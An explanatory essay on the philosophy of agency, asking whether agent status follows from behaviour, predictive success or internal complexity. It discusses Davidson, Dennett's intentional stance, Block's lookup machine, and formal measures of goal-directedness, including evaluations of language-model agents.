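# The non-extensionality of agency: whether agent status can be inferred from behaviour, predictive accuracy or internal complexity

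## What does it mean to say that agency is not extensional?

The non-extensionality of agency is the thesis that nobody can establish whether something is an agent from its behaviour, from the success of predictions that treat it as an agent, or from its internal complexity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* entry defines an agent, in general terms, as a being with the capacity to act. Agent status, or agenthood, means either the fact that something is an agent or somebody's judgment that it is.

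The name comes from the Axionic Agency papers, a series on the alignment of AI systems that David McFadzean published in the winter of 2025–26; *The Axionic Constitution* has the language model ChatGPT 5.2 as its second author. *Axionic Papers*, a reader's study notes on the series, lists the three rejected criteria under *Agenthood as a Fixed Point (AFP)*: observed behaviour, predictive accuracy and internal complexity. McFadzean replaces them with a kind of necessity, by which something is an agent for a system if the system could not coherently refuse to treat it as one. The dispute over the criteria is much older. Philosophers have long tied agency to intentional action, an idea that goes back to Aristotle and Hume, and they have disagreed about what intentional action requires.

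Writers differ on how widely the word "agent" applies. In the broadest sense, anything that causes a change is an agent, so agents are virtually everywhere. David Poole and Alan Mackworth's AI textbook, in a passage that the programmer Simon Willison (2025) quotes, counts worms, dogs, thermostats, airplanes and countries as agents. The Axionic post *Sentience Without Sovereignty* (2025) excludes animals, including dogs, because it requires an agent to model branching futures, own its policies and be able to revise its own preferences, and holds that animals do none of this. Yet the post accepts that animals have feelings, short-horizon planning and something like episodic memory. The two texts disagree about the standard for agency more than about dogs, so further observation of dogs would do little to resolve the disagreement.

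*Sentience Without Sovereignty* also differs from Dung's *Understanding Artificial Agency* in treating agency as a sharp threshold. Dung describes a system by a profile of how goal-directed and autonomous it is, how directly it can affect the world, how far ahead it plans, and whether it acts for reasons. The non-extensionality thesis can be stated on either view. If agency comes in degrees, the thesis is that behaviour, predictive accuracy and internal complexity do not determine the degree.

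A system's behaviour is the mapping from every history of inputs it could receive to the output it would give. AI researchers call this mapping a policy. Observed behaviour is the finite part of the mapping that people have seen so far.

### Two programs in a corridor

The term "extensional" comes from logic and is easiest to explain with functions. Mathematics students now learn that a function is a set of input-output pairs with one output for each input, a definition that Taylor's *Practical Foundations of Mathematics* traces to Dirichlet in 1829. This definition leaves out the method of calculation, so "add one" and "add two, then subtract one" are the same function because they give the same result for every number. The entry on *The Lambda Calculus* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts this with the idea of a function as a rule for getting from input to output. Taken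 as rules, the two calculations are arguably different functions, since one has a step that the other lacks. A property of a function is extensional if it depends only on the input-output pairs, and non-extensional if it can also depend on the rule.

Now picture a corridor of three squares, numbered from left to right, with a token on one of them. A program receives two numbers, the square where the token stands and a target square, and puts out one of three moves. That makes nine possible inputs, with these outputs:

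| | Target 1 | Target 2 | Target 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Token on 1** | stay | right | right |
| **Token on 2** | left | stay | right |
| **Token on 3** | left | left | stay |

One program gets these outputs by planning. For each move the walls allow, it computes where the token would land and counts the squares from there to the target, then outputs the move with the smallest count. With the token on square 1 and the target on square 3, staying leaves two squares to go and moving right leaves one, so the program outputs "right". The other program stores the nine entries and looks up the output by row and column, without any model of walls, distances or consequences. The two programs give the same output for all nine inputs, so they compute the same function by different procedures.

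Suppose someone says that the planner is an agent, though a very small one, and that the table reader is not. Even a complete record of the token's moves could not support this distinction. Predictive success could not support it either, because an observer who expects the token to head for its target will be right in all nine cases about both programs. So if the distinction is real, agent status is not a property of the function that both programs compute.

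The two programs in the corridor differ in a way that could affect whether each is an agent, if agency depends on more than behaviour. The example does not show that it does. Someone who thinks agency is just reliable steering toward a target can still call both programs agents, or neither if three squares seem too few.

Internal complexity is not a property of the function either, and the two programs can differ in it, so the case against complexity needs a different argument from the case against behaviour. The difference in complexity has little to do with planning. With three squares, the table has nine entries and is probably the shorter program. With a thousand squares, it needs a million entries, while the planner needs only a new number for the length of the corridor. The planner is then the shorter program, although it still plans and the table reader still looks things up.

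In the philosophy of language, "extensional" has a slightly different meaning, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. Two descriptions are extensionally equivalent if they pick out the same thing in the actual world, and intensionally equivalent if they do so in every possible world. "The highest mountain on earth" and "the highest mountain in the Himalayas" are only extensionally equivalent, because the highest mountain on earth might have been somewhere else. The corridor programs agree on every input they could receive, so even the stricter test counts them as equivalent. A concept that distinguishes them has to be finer still, and philosophers call such concepts hyperintensional. This matters for agents because watching a system reveals only how it responds to the inputs that have come up. Two systems may match on all of those and differ on the next one, in which case they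 have different policies and a longer test could reveal the difference. But no test of outputs, however long, can distinguish the planner from the table reader.

### Three senses of "non-extensional"

So far, "non-extensional" has been used in a functional sense, meaning that a system's input-output function does not determine whether it is an agent. The word can also be used to make two other claims about agency, neither of which follows from the corridor example.

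The extension of a word is the set of things to which it applies, and one can try to define a word by pointing to members of that set. "Agents are humans and things like them" is a definition of this kind. Agency is non-extensional in the definitional sense if no such list can define it. A parrot is like a human in having a voice, and a company is like one in being able to sign a contract, but the definition doesn't specify which likeness counts. McFadzean also worries that a system with better and better models of the world could redescribe the examples until they no longer qualified. The notes on *Agenthood as a Fixed Point (AFP)* give an example of the reasoning he wants to rule out: "Humans are not agents; they are heuristic subroutines."

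Defining agency by example and ignoring procedure are independent faults. The definition "An agent is anything that reaches its target from every starting square" lists no examples, yet it does not distinguish the planner from the table reader. A bare list could distinguish them by including the planner and omitting the table reader.

In the strong, Axionic sense, agent status does not follow from any outward or measured fact. Reflective necessity alone determines it, meaning what some judging system needs in order to stay coherent. The corridor example does not establish this by itself, because someone who accepts that procedure matters can still read the two programs' code and conclude that one of them is an agent. In the strong sense, reading the code would not be enough, because the code of the judged system does not show what the judging system needs. The Axionic writings do not always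 keep to the strong sense. *Sentience Without Sovereignty* settles the case of animals by their mental architecture, and its evidence includes studies of how rats replay possible paths in the hippocampus.

### Davidson's extensional agency

Davidson seems to hold the opposite view in "Agency" (1971), one of the best-known papers in the philosophy of action. He writes that "the expression of agency is itself purely extensional" (reprinted in *Essays on Actions and Events*, 2001).

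Davidson asked which events in a person's life are things the person did and which merely happened to them. His main example is spilling coffee. A person may spill the coffee on purpose. A person who empties the cup on purpose, believing it holds tea, spills the coffee unintentionally, but spilling it is still their act. If somebody else jiggles the person's hand and the coffee spills, the person has not acted. Davidson's rule is that a person is the agent of an event if there is some description of what they did under which it was intentional. The person who thought the coffee was tea is therefore the agent of the spill, because they intentionally emptied the cup.

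Davidson's criterion for identifying a person's deeds relies on how sentences about intention work. Hamlet intentionally kills the man behind the arras, a wall hanging. The man is Polonius, but Hamlet does not intentionally kill Polonius. Replacing "the man behind the arras" with "Polonius" turns a true sentence into a false one, and logicians call sentences that allow this intensional, with an "s". Without the word "intentionally", the same replacement keeps the sentence true. If Hamlet killed the man behind the arras, and that man was Polonius, then Hamlet killed Polonius, whatever he thought he was doing. The relation between a person and a deed is therefore extensional, meaning that it holds however we describe either of them, even though the criterion used to find it is intensional.

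None of this conflicts with the thesis. Davidson's extensionality concerns two descriptions of one event, whereas the corridor contains two systems that happen to share a function. "Agency" does not imply that systems with the same function must have the same status. Davidson also assumes that there is a person and distinguishes what that person does from other events, while the thesis is about which things count as agents.

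If anything, his cases favour the thesis. Tripping over a rug is normally not an action, but it is one when somebody does it deliberately, and a good actor could make the two look the same. This example involves a single movement rather than a whole policy, so it does not extend to the planner and the table reader. He also gives some support to the Axionic worry about redescription. If a human being is identical to a certain bundle of heuristics, then the bundle did whatever the human did, and redescribing the human as a bundle does not remove any of those actions.

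Davidson did not think that he had explained what agency is. His criterion relies on intention, which he considered more obscure than agency, and in the introduction to the volume he conceded that he had not answered the request for an analysis. Anyone who applies his rule to a thermostat or a program must first decide whether it has intentions, which raises the same dispute over behaviour and inner states.

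### Evidence for agency and what agency is

Arguments about agency often conflate the constitutive claim that behaviour does not make something an agent with the evidential claim that behaviour does not show that something is an agent.

Fever and infection illustrate the difference between evidence for a condition and the condition itself. Suppose that 10 patients in 100 have an infection and 8 of them run a fever, as do 9 of the other 90, because of heatstroke or a reaction to a drug. A doctor who knows only that a patient has a fever should raise the chance of infection from 10% to 8 in 17, about 47%. Fever is therefore good evidence of infection, but the two are distinct. Two of the infected patients have no fever, and a tablet that lowers the temperature does not remove the bacteria. Even if all infected patients ran a fever and nobody else did, the infection would still be the microbe's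 invasion of the body and the fever an effect of it.

Behaviour could be evidence of agency without constituting it, as fever is evidence of infection. The strength of that evidence would depend on how often things that are not agents behave in the same way. In a three-square corridor, behaviour is only weak evidence of agency, because a table of nine stored entries can produce the same behaviour as a planner.

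Some philosophers would reject the comparison. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the instrumentalism of Daniel Dennett, whose "intentional stance" means predicting what a thing will do by treating it as rational and as having beliefs and desires. On that view, predictive success determines when to ascribe agency, and nothing further corresponds to the microbe behind the fever. Most defenders of the standard theory, which explains intentional action by the mental states that cause it, are realists, who hold that ascribing beliefs and desires to something is correct only if it has the right internal states.

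The Axionic texts are more consistent about what constitutes agency than about what counts as evidence of it. They define an "Axion" as an agent whose available choices exclude changes to itself that would destroy its capacity to evaluate. *Axions as a Type of Agency* (2025) states that two systems may behave indistinguishably though only one is an Axion. This is a coherent claim about what makes something an Axion. But the *Axionic Agency FAQ* also claims that no system can keep imitating an Axion and stay stable under reflection unless it really has the structure of one. If so, stability through many rounds of self-modification would be strong behavioural evidence that a system is an Axion.

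In the notes on *Agenthood as a Fixed Point (AFP)*, the objection to behavioural appearance is that systems can game it. But a measure that can be gamed can still be useful. Patients can fake a fever by warming a thermometer on a lamp, yet doctors still take temperatures, and they guard against faking by watching the patient take the reading.

### What hangs on the verdict

Prediction is the least demanding reason to treat something as an agent. A chess player facing a computer can predict its moves better by supposing that it is trying to win, but this doesn't show that anyone owes the computer anything. McFadzean calls something an "epistemic agent" if a system must model it as an agent in order to predict it well. Adversaries and competitors are the usual examples. Being an epistemic agent doesn't give something standing, meaning a claim to have its authority or consent count.

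Davidson observed that attributions of agency are typically accusations or assignments of responsibility, while attributions of intention typically excuse or justify. In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) set out when a court should treat AI-generated conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose, and they apply the test to wrongful death claims against a chatbot provider. They conclude that the law can give artificial agency legal consequences without attributing personhood, consciousness or moral standing to AI systems, and that humans remain responsible. A legal finding of agency could therefore be quite narrow. Dung raises the possibility that agency contributes to moral status, and also connects agency to the question of when AI systems might seek power.

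Authority is the main Axionic concern. A "sovereign agent" is one that belongs to the chain of creation, endorsement, delegation and consent from which a system's own authority derives. Neither intelligence nor competence qualifies an agent for that chain. The *Axionic Agency FAQ* reports a result about succession in which a candidate whose behaviour is bit-for-bit identical to the legitimate successor's is denied authority under the rules solely because its origin is untrusted.

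A successor that copies an agent's behaviour but is denied its authority is weaker evidence than it may seem that behaviour does not determine agent status. Authority depends on where it came from, which behaviour does not reveal. An identical twin who can reproduce her sister's signature perfectly has no right to draw on her sister's bank account, yet she is clearly an agent. The rejected successor may likewise be as much an agent as the one it copies.

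## How does one treat something as an agent in order to predict it?

To predict something by treating it as an agent, an observer works out what it would be reasonable for the thing to do and expects it to do that. In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett (1971) described this method alongside two others and called all three "stances". Computer scientists later turned the idea into formulas that calculate a number from a system's behaviour. It matters what goes into this number, because it is easy to mistake for a measurement of agency itself.

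### Three ways to predict a chess computer

Dennett's main example is a person playing chess against a computer who wants to predict its next move. The person could trace the electricity through the machine until it prints an answer. This is the physical stance, which means predicting from a thing's physical state and the laws of nature. It would work in principle, but nobody could finish the calculation for a chess computer. People mostly use the physical stance for breakdowns, as when they predict that an unplugged computer will do nothing.

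A person who has the program can instead follow its instructions by hand and see which move comes out. This is the design stance, which means predicting from what each part is for, assuming that every part works as designed. It doesn't require physics. For example, anyone who knows typewriters can predict that the bell will ring near the margin without knowing what metal it is made of.

By 1971 the best chess programs were too complex for even their designers to predict in this way. An opponent did better to work out the best move and assume that the computer would make it. An opponent who does this takes the intentional stance, which means crediting the computer with goals, such as checkmate, and with information about the position, and then asking what a rational player would do. The prediction fails if the program plays badly, even when the machine has no fault. Dennett saw no conflict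 between the stances. The same person could take the intentional stance as the computer's opponent, the design stance when improving the program and the physical stance when repairing the machine.

Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, spelled out the intentional stance as a procedure:

1. Decide to treat the thing as a rational agent.
2. Work out which beliefs it ought to have, given its place in the world and its purpose.
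3. Work out which desires it ought to have, on the same grounds.
4. Predict that it will act to further those desires in the light of those beliefs.

The thing ought to believe the truths that bear on its interests and that its experience has made available to it. People ought to want survival, food, comfort and the absence of pain, among other basic things. A false belief needs a special explanation, which usually involves true beliefs. For example, somebody may accept a falsehood because they heard it from a friend they rightly believe to be clever and honest. The observer starts by assuming that the thing is perfectly rational and lowers the estimate when it falls short.

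In an example from Dennett's earlier paper, a mouse can see a cat on its left and cheese on its right. The mouse ought to believe that they are there, and it ought to want to avoid the cat and eat the cheese, so an observer can predict that it will go right. The observer doesn't need to know anything about mouse brains or how this mouse has behaved in mazes.

The procedure also applies to new situations. Dennett imagined a mouse that has learned to take exactly four steps forward and press a bar with its nose. The experimenter then moves the bar an inch farther away. If the mouse had learned only a sequence of bodily movements, it would take four steps and jab its nose into the air. Someone taking the intentional stance would expect it to take a fifth step.

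But Dennett also held that predicting a thing's behaviour successfully reveals little about how it works. An intentional prediction does not assume a particular design, so its success cannot confirm or refute one. For example, the same prediction fits both corridor programs. He compared intentional explanations to loans. A scientist who says that one part of the brain sends a message to another has assumed something clever enough to read it, and must eventually repay the loan by describing a mechanism that does the reading.

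### What it takes to be a believer

In 1971 Dennett defined an intentional system as one whose behaviour somebody can explain and predict by ascribing beliefs and desires to it, and he added that the definition does not require the system really to have them. Ten years later he dropped this reservation and wrote that "all there is to being a true believer" is being a system whose behaviour the intentional strategy reliably predicts. In the terms of the previous section, this is a constitutive claim. Dennett was writing about believers, but the strategy is to treat the thing as a rational agent, so the claim carries over naturally to agents that act on beliefs and desires.

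*Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) makes the weaker claim that, if one takes the intentional-stance criterion seriously, the usefulness of ascribing agency to AI systems is at least good evidence that they really are intentional agents.

The strong claim seems to count too many things as agents. Dennett raised this problem himself, using a lectern as his example. If we suppose that the lectern is rational, believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there, we can predict that it will stay put, and it does. He answered that we learn nothing from this prediction, because we already knew the lectern would not move and made up the beliefs and desires to fit. With people, animals and chess computers, however, the intentional stance often lets us make predictions that we could not practically make any other way.

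That answer raises a second problem, because what is practical depends on who is predicting. The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined Martians so good at physics that they could predict every human movement particle by particle. They would have no use for the intentional stance, so it would seem to follow that humans are believers for some observers and not for others. Dennett replied that the Martians would miss a pattern in human behaviour. When a stockbroker orders 500 shares of General Motors, the Martians can predict exactly how the broker's fingers will move, but countless other movements, by other people, would have placed the same order and had the same effect on the market. This pattern exists whether or not anyone looks for it, an idea Dennett later developed in "Real Patterns". On his account, observers can choose whether to take the stance, but how well it would work is an objective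 fact.

Dennett also thought that a system's internal workings matter. He was willing to grant a thermostat about half a dozen beliefs, but with very little content, because the same mechanism could control the water in a tank or the speed of a train, and so little about it makes its states concern heat. Suppose an engineer gives the thermostat eyes that recognise shivering people, enough geography to infer that Winnipeg is cold in December, and the ability to buy its own fuel. Its internal workings have to become far more complicated, and there are fewer other jobs it could do. A system whose behaviour is rich enough to make the intentional stance really useful therefore needs complex and specialised internal workings.

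Dennett left open what inner organisation makes a believer's behaviour predictable. Many cognitive scientists expected to find a separate brain state for each belief, built from parts as a sentence is built from words. He thought some version of this was probably correct, but he regarded it as a further empirical hypothesis, and people would still be believers if it turned out to be false. On this view, a system's inner organisation explains why its behaviour can be predicted, but having a particular kind of organisation is not an extra condition for being a believer.

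### Comparing goals with fixed rules

Dennett gave no measure of how much better the intentional stance has to do. Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg proposed one in *Agents and Devices* (2018). They leave out the design stance and compare two kinds of model of the same system. A device model predicts the system's next output, or the probabilities of its possible outputs, directly from what has happened so far. An agent model contains a goal, represented by a function that scores outcomes, and works out which outputs would best serve that goal in the system's surroundings, allowing for some mistakes.

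The observer combines the models on each list into a mixture, which is a weighted average of the probabilities that the models assign to the observed outputs. The observer therefore doesn't have to pick one goal or rule in advance. The observer starts with a probability of 1/2 that the system is an agent and 1/2 that it is a device, then uses Bayes' rule to revise these probabilities in light of the observations.

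Suppose a system makes eight moves, each to the left or to the right, in eight different situations. The observer's list of agent models has 32 equally weighted goals. Each goal dictates all eight moves, and only one matches what the system did, so the agent mixture gives the record a probability of 1/32, or 2⁻⁵. The list of device models contains every table that assigns left or right to the eight situations. There are 256 such tables, also equally weighted, and again only one matches. The device mixture gives the record a probability of 1/256, or 2⁻⁸. Hence:

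P(agent | record) = (½ × 2⁻⁵) ÷ (½ × 2⁻⁵ + ½ × 2⁻⁸) = 8/9

Both lists contain a model that fits perfectly. "Agent" is more probable only because the observer spread the weight over fewer goals than tables. If the list had 256 goals and still only one fit, the probability of "agent" would be 1/2. Further observation raises the probability only if it includes new situations. If the system makes eight more moves in eight new situations and the same goal predicts them all, the probability rises to 2048/2049. If the old situations recur, it stays at 8/9, because the matching table predicts the repeats as well as the goal does.

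Orseau and colleagues tried the method on a triangle moving around a small simulated grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Each of their four agent models had one balloon as its goal. Their device models reacted only to the triangle's last move and the kind of cell in front of it. That makes 24 combinations and more than 10¹⁴ possible sets of responses, though the models also allowed for some randomness. The table gives the negative natural logarithm of the probability each mixture assigned to the moves. A lower number means a better prediction, and a difference of 2.3 means one mixture gave the moves ten times the probability that the other did.

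| What the triangle did | Cost, device models | Cost, agent models | Probability of "agent" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | 0.00 |
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | 1.00 |
| Reached the blue balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.53 | 72.04 | 1.00 |
| Turned whenever it met a wall | 20.09 | 45.55 | 0.00 |
| Headed for one balloon, then for another | 64.49 | 30.30 | 1.00 |
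| Made 100 random moves | 141.64 | 144.11 | 0.08 |

Most of these verdicts agree with what a person would say on seeing the path. For the triangle that changed its mind, the verdict depended on which agent models were used, even though the path was the same. Agent models that can switch goals along the way gave the cost of 30.30. Models that keep a single goal throughout gave a cost of 92.14, well above the device models' 64.49, so the verdict would have been "device".

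When the moves were random, both mixtures predicted slightly worse than blind guessing among the four directions, which gives a total log loss of about 138.6 nats over 100 moves. The calculation still gave "device" a probability of 0.92, because it has to divide all the probability between the two lists, however badly both of them predict.

Orseau and colleagues call their result a subjective probability and state that it reflects the observer's biases and background knowledge. An answer of 8/9 therefore depends on both the record of behaviour and two weighted lists of models, so it is not a property of the system alone. It is objective in the sense that anyone who applies the same weighted lists to the same record will get the same answer.

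It also does not mean that the system plans. Orseau and colleagues mention the policy network of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. The network plays well by responding to the position on the board, without searching through future moves. A mechanical description of the network would be a huge list of numbers, while "it wants to win" is very short, so they see a strong case for taking the intentional stance towards it. In the corridor, the planner and the table reader would get the same probability of being agents, because the calculation uses only their behaviour.

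The result depends on the lists even when the list of devices is as large as possible. Orseau and colleagues consider a list of every computable rule, with more weight on rules that have shorter programs. A program that works out the best action for a goal is itself a computable rule, so this list already includes every computable agent. The agent models can then gain only a limited advantage, and the limit depends on the length of the program that turns goals into actions. Orseau and colleagues suggest also giving less weight to slow programs, which weakens the limit.

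### Comparing goals with guesswork

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) defines a measure called maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. It is how much better one can predict a system by supposing that it pursues a goal than by guessing at random. The comparison does not include device models.

Their simplest case is a mouse with cheese either to its left or to its right. The mouse sees where the cheese is and moves left or right. The observer picks a candidate goal by scoring the outcomes, say +1 if the mouse gets the cheese and −1 if it does not. A mouse can pursue cheese without being very good at it, so the observer needs a model for every level of success. For each level, MacDermott and colleagues use the most random behaviour that achieves it, which avoids assuming anything beyond the goal and the success rate. They call this "maximum entropy" because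 entropy measures randomness.

With a single choice, these models have a simple form. The probability of each option is proportional to e raised to the power β × u, where u is the score the option is expected to bring and β is a number for how reliably the mouse follows the goal. If β is 0, the mouse moves at random. As β grows, the mouse takes the better option more and more often. The measure uses whichever β predicts the mouse best:

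MEG = max over β of the average of [ ln m(d | s) − ln(1/n) ]

Here s is what the mouse sees, d is the move it makes, m(d | s) is the probability the model assigns to that move, and n is the number of options. The average is over what the mouse actually does. For a series of decisions, the observer adds up the bracketed terms for each decision.

If a mouse goes for the cheese 90% of the time, the best model gives the cheese a probability of 0.9, which requires a β of about 1.10. The average logarithm of the probability the model gives to the mouse's choice is 0.9 × ln 0.9 + 0.1 × ln 0.1, or about −0.325. For a coin toss it is ln 0.5, or about −0.693. The mouse's score is the difference, about 0.37 nats (the unit of information for natural logarithms). A mouse that moves at random scores 0, and one that always takes the cheese scores 0.69. In MacDermott and colleagues' example, the mouse succeeds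 80% of the time and scores 0.19.

One can read the score as an amount of evidence. If the 90% mouse takes the cheese in nine of ten trials, the goal model makes that sequence about 40 times as probable as coin tossing does. A mouse that avoids the cheese 90% of the time also scores 0.37, since a negative β predicts its behaviour just as well. MacDermott and colleagues point out that an observer can add a minus sign to tell seeking from avoiding. The highest possible score grows with the number of decisions and options, so raw scores from different tasks are hard to compare.

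Often the observer doesn't know what goal to test, but can try a whole class of scoring functions and keep the highest result. MacDermott and colleagues did this in CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid in which the system has to reach a corner without falling off a cliff, while a simulated wind sometimes pushes it towards the edge. As they made the behaviour more random, the score fell towards 0, both for the true goal and for the best goal in the class. Then they enlarged the target area from one square to as many as four. The score for the true goal fell, because success had become easier and so was weaker evidence of aiming. The score for the best goal in the class stayed high, because the system always went to the nearest target squares, and a narrower goal of reaching just those squares fitted its behaviour better than the true goal did.

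As the CliffWorld result illustrates, a high score shows that behaviour comes close to maximising some scoring function, but leaves open whether that function is the system's own goal. *The Veto Variable* (2026), which relies on this kind of measure, interprets high scores this way. A low score also depends on the observer's choices. MacDermott and colleagues warn that a system may be pursuing something that nobody thought to measure, and they describe MEG as the evidence that a given set of variables provides about goal-directedness. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) goes further and concludes that no such measure can be objective.

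MEG and the agents-and-devices probability can disagree about the same system because they compare goals with different alternatives. A reflex that always turns the mouse towards the smell of cheese scores the full 0.69, since MEG compares the goal only with coin tossing. Orseau and colleagues' agents-and-devices probability also depends on whether a short rule predicts the mouse equally well, as one would for a reflex.

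### Later work on these methods

Some researchers ask whether a system's physical workings are consistent with interpreting it as a rational agent, instead of comparing predictions. Biehl and Virgo (2022) do this in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*. A POMDP is a decision problem in which the agent cannot see the full state of the world and has to act on beliefs about it. Given a system and such a problem, one can in principle check whether the system's internal states change as rational beliefs should and whether its outputs are the best ones given those beliefs.

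*Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2024) proves that if the observer may freely choose the problem a system is solving, every system has at least one reading in terms of goals and beliefs, though the reading may be trivial. For any system without randomness, the observer can construct an imagined environment in which its actual behaviour is the only optimal one, because any departure would make success impossible. The result covers Dennett's example of a lectern, which can be read as wanting to stay where it is. McGregor and colleagues present it as a challenge to the approach of Orseau and colleagues, since being optimal for some goal cannot distinguish agents from anything else. Orseau and colleagues' 2018 method avoids the trivial readings only because the observer leaves them off the list of goals or gives them little weight.

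Xu and Rivera (2024) tried to make the measurement practical for larger systems in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, which builds on the 2018 paper. They measure how many times more likely a policy is to result from picking a random goal and solving for it than from picking at random among all policies. A trained classifier estimates this ratio. In randomly generated problems with ten states and four actions, the policies that the classifier rated as more goal-directed tended to keep more states within reach and to get stuck in one place less often.

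Xu and Rivera then fine-tuned copies of the language model Llama-2-7B, correcting some on a single random word fragment per text and others on every fragment. A classifier could use the models' internal activity to tell the two groups apart, even on a dataset it had not seen. The experiment is only weak evidence about goals in language models, because sparse correction is a loose analogy for a distant goal.

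A different problem is that a system may do badly at a task because it lacks the skill. A mouse that badly wants cheese but has no sense of smell will look random, and MEG will be near 0. Tom Everitt, one of the creators of MEG, addressed this in later work. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as the share of its ability that a system puts to use:

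goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) ÷ (best result its abilities allow − random result)

Suppose a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. Random choices would give 15 cm on average, full use of its abilities would give 18 cm, and it builds 17 cm. It scores 2/3 because it gained 2 of the 3 cm available above the random average. A model with weak abilities can still score 1 if it uses them fully. To estimate the best result a model could achieve, Everitt and colleagues tested each ability separately, for example by asking it only to estimate a block's height from noisy measurements. Most of the models they tested in March and April 2025 fell short of a full score, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash coming closest. Models commonly took too few measurements when measuring was just one step in a larger task. Because the experimenters set the goal,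 the score measures how fully a model works towards an assigned task, not what goals, if any, it has of its own.

The most recent extension, *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026), adds evidence from inside the system. The researchers had the language model GPT-OSS-20B find its way to a goal square on a grid. When the model needed a key to open a door on the way, it succeeded every time. When they removed the door but left the now useless key, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves took it towards the key. An observer who saw only the moves might wonder whether collecting keys had become one of the model's goals.

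Arghal and colleagues also trained probes, small programs for extracting information from a network's internal activity. The probes recovered a rough map of the grid, with the approximate positions of the model and the goal, and some of the model's upcoming moves. The model's actions broadly agreed with this map, so the researchers could judge a move against the positions on this map as well as the real ones. A move that looks aimless on the real grid may make sense on the model's map.

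## Why does observed behaviour not settle whether something is an agent?

Arghal and colleagues used probes because a model's moves alone left its goals unclear. One reason for doubt is that observers see only part of what a system does. According to other arguments, even a system's complete policy leaves open how it works, what its goal is, and whether it has a goal at all. Defenders of behavioural evidence can answer some of these arguments by experimenting on a system's surroundings instead of just watching it.

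### What a finite record leaves open

Suppose an observer has seen the three-square corridor program respond to six of the nine possible inputs, and the token headed for its target every time. Each of the other three inputs could produce any of three moves, so 27 policies fit the record, and only one of them always heads for the target. The simulated triangle that Orseau and colleagues studied had four possible moves in each of 24 situations. An observer who has seen it respond consistently in ten of those situations is left with 4¹⁴ possible sets of fixed responses, or about 268 million. If the system has a memory, the record is never complete, because the same input after a new history counts as a new case. Such a program could head for its target a thousand times and never do so again.

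Short records of behaviour can mislead people in practice. *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (Block, 1981) describes a program by Joseph Weizenbaum that imitated a psychiatrist in about two hundred lines of code. It looked for key words, so a sentence about the user's father triggered a stock question about fathers. When it found no key word, it could return to something the user had typed earlier. The program was very good at fooling people in short conversations, but it rarely fooled people for long if they set out to explore its limits.

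Inferring agency from a finite record of behaviour is an ordinary problem of induction. People know that copper conducts electricity without having tested every piece of it. A finite record makes verdicts about agency uncertain, but that uncertainty is no reason to think that agency is anything more than behaviour. Someone who thinks agency is only a matter of behaviour can say that it depends on the complete policy and that the record is evidence about that policy.

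### Block's lookup machine

Block attacks a view of this kind, which holds that a system is intelligent if it has the capacity to reply sensibly to any series of remarks, including remarks that nobody happens to make. Weizenbaum's program lacks that capacity, so it is not a counterexample. Block uses "intelligence" to mean having thought or reason at all, not being cleverer than others.

Block also thought that the usual objections to behaviourism failed against this account. A good enough actor can show every sign of pain without being in pain, but pretending perfectly to be intelligent seems to require intelligence. He therefore needed a different kind of example.

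*On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test* (McDermott, 2013) quotes Block's design for a machine that talks with a human judge for an hour. The machine stores every possible conversation of that length in which its own side is sensible. Each time the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with the exchange so far, picks one at random and prints its next sentence. In a second version, the programmers choose a single sensible reply to each thing the judge could type at each point. Block concluded that the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster", and that any intelligence in its replies is the programmers'.

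Block concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the information processing that produces it, a doctrine he calls psychologism. It rules out some ways of producing behaviour but allows many others, so intelligent beings don't have to think as humans do. Block imagines Martians who trade with humans, write for their journals and behave just like them, but whose psychological mechanisms turn out to be very different. He considers it obvious that they would still be intelligent.

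The argument carries over to agency only if an agent must also think or reason in some way. Someone who identifies agency with reliable steering toward a target can call the lookup machine an agent. But the machine does answer one objection to the corridor example, that the table reader may seem not to be an agent only because three squares are too few. The machine's task, an hour of sensible conversation on any subject, is not small.

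A lookup table for anything complicated is enormous. It needs an entry for every series of inputs the system might have received so far. As McDermott notes, the entries can omit the machine's own earlier replies if the table fixes one reply for each series, because the inputs then determine them. Suppose a system receives one of four possible observations at each step and must respond every time. Over 20 steps, the number of entries is:

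4 + 4² + 4³ + … + 4²⁰ = (4²¹ − 4) ÷ 3 ≈ 1.47 trillion

Ten steps would need only about 1.4 million entries, and each further step makes the table about four times as large. A table for conversation would be far larger, even though McDermott limits each of the judge's remarks to 500 characters. With only 26 letters and a space, the judge could open with more than 10⁷¹⁵ different remarks of exactly that length, whereas the observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms.

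The blog post *in support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015) argues against Block that no machine could pass the Turing test by memorising its answers. If so, a real system that talks sensibly for an hour must be doing something other than looking up whole conversations. How much more its talk shows depends on whether limits on size force a system to have an agent-like internal structure. But Block's claim is about what intelligence is, so his memorising machine only needs to be conceivable and to lack intelligence, even if nobody could build it.

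McDermott disputes that the machine lacks intelligence. He points out that the table need not come from people writing out replies. If cognitive scientists had a program that modelled a human mind, an automatic procedure could turn it into a table by working out all its replies in advance. In the same way, running the corridor planner on all nine inputs produces the nine entries that the table reader stores. McDermott argues that people should grant the table version whatever mental states they would grant the original program. He thinks people dismiss the machine because they look at its simple search routine and forget the table.

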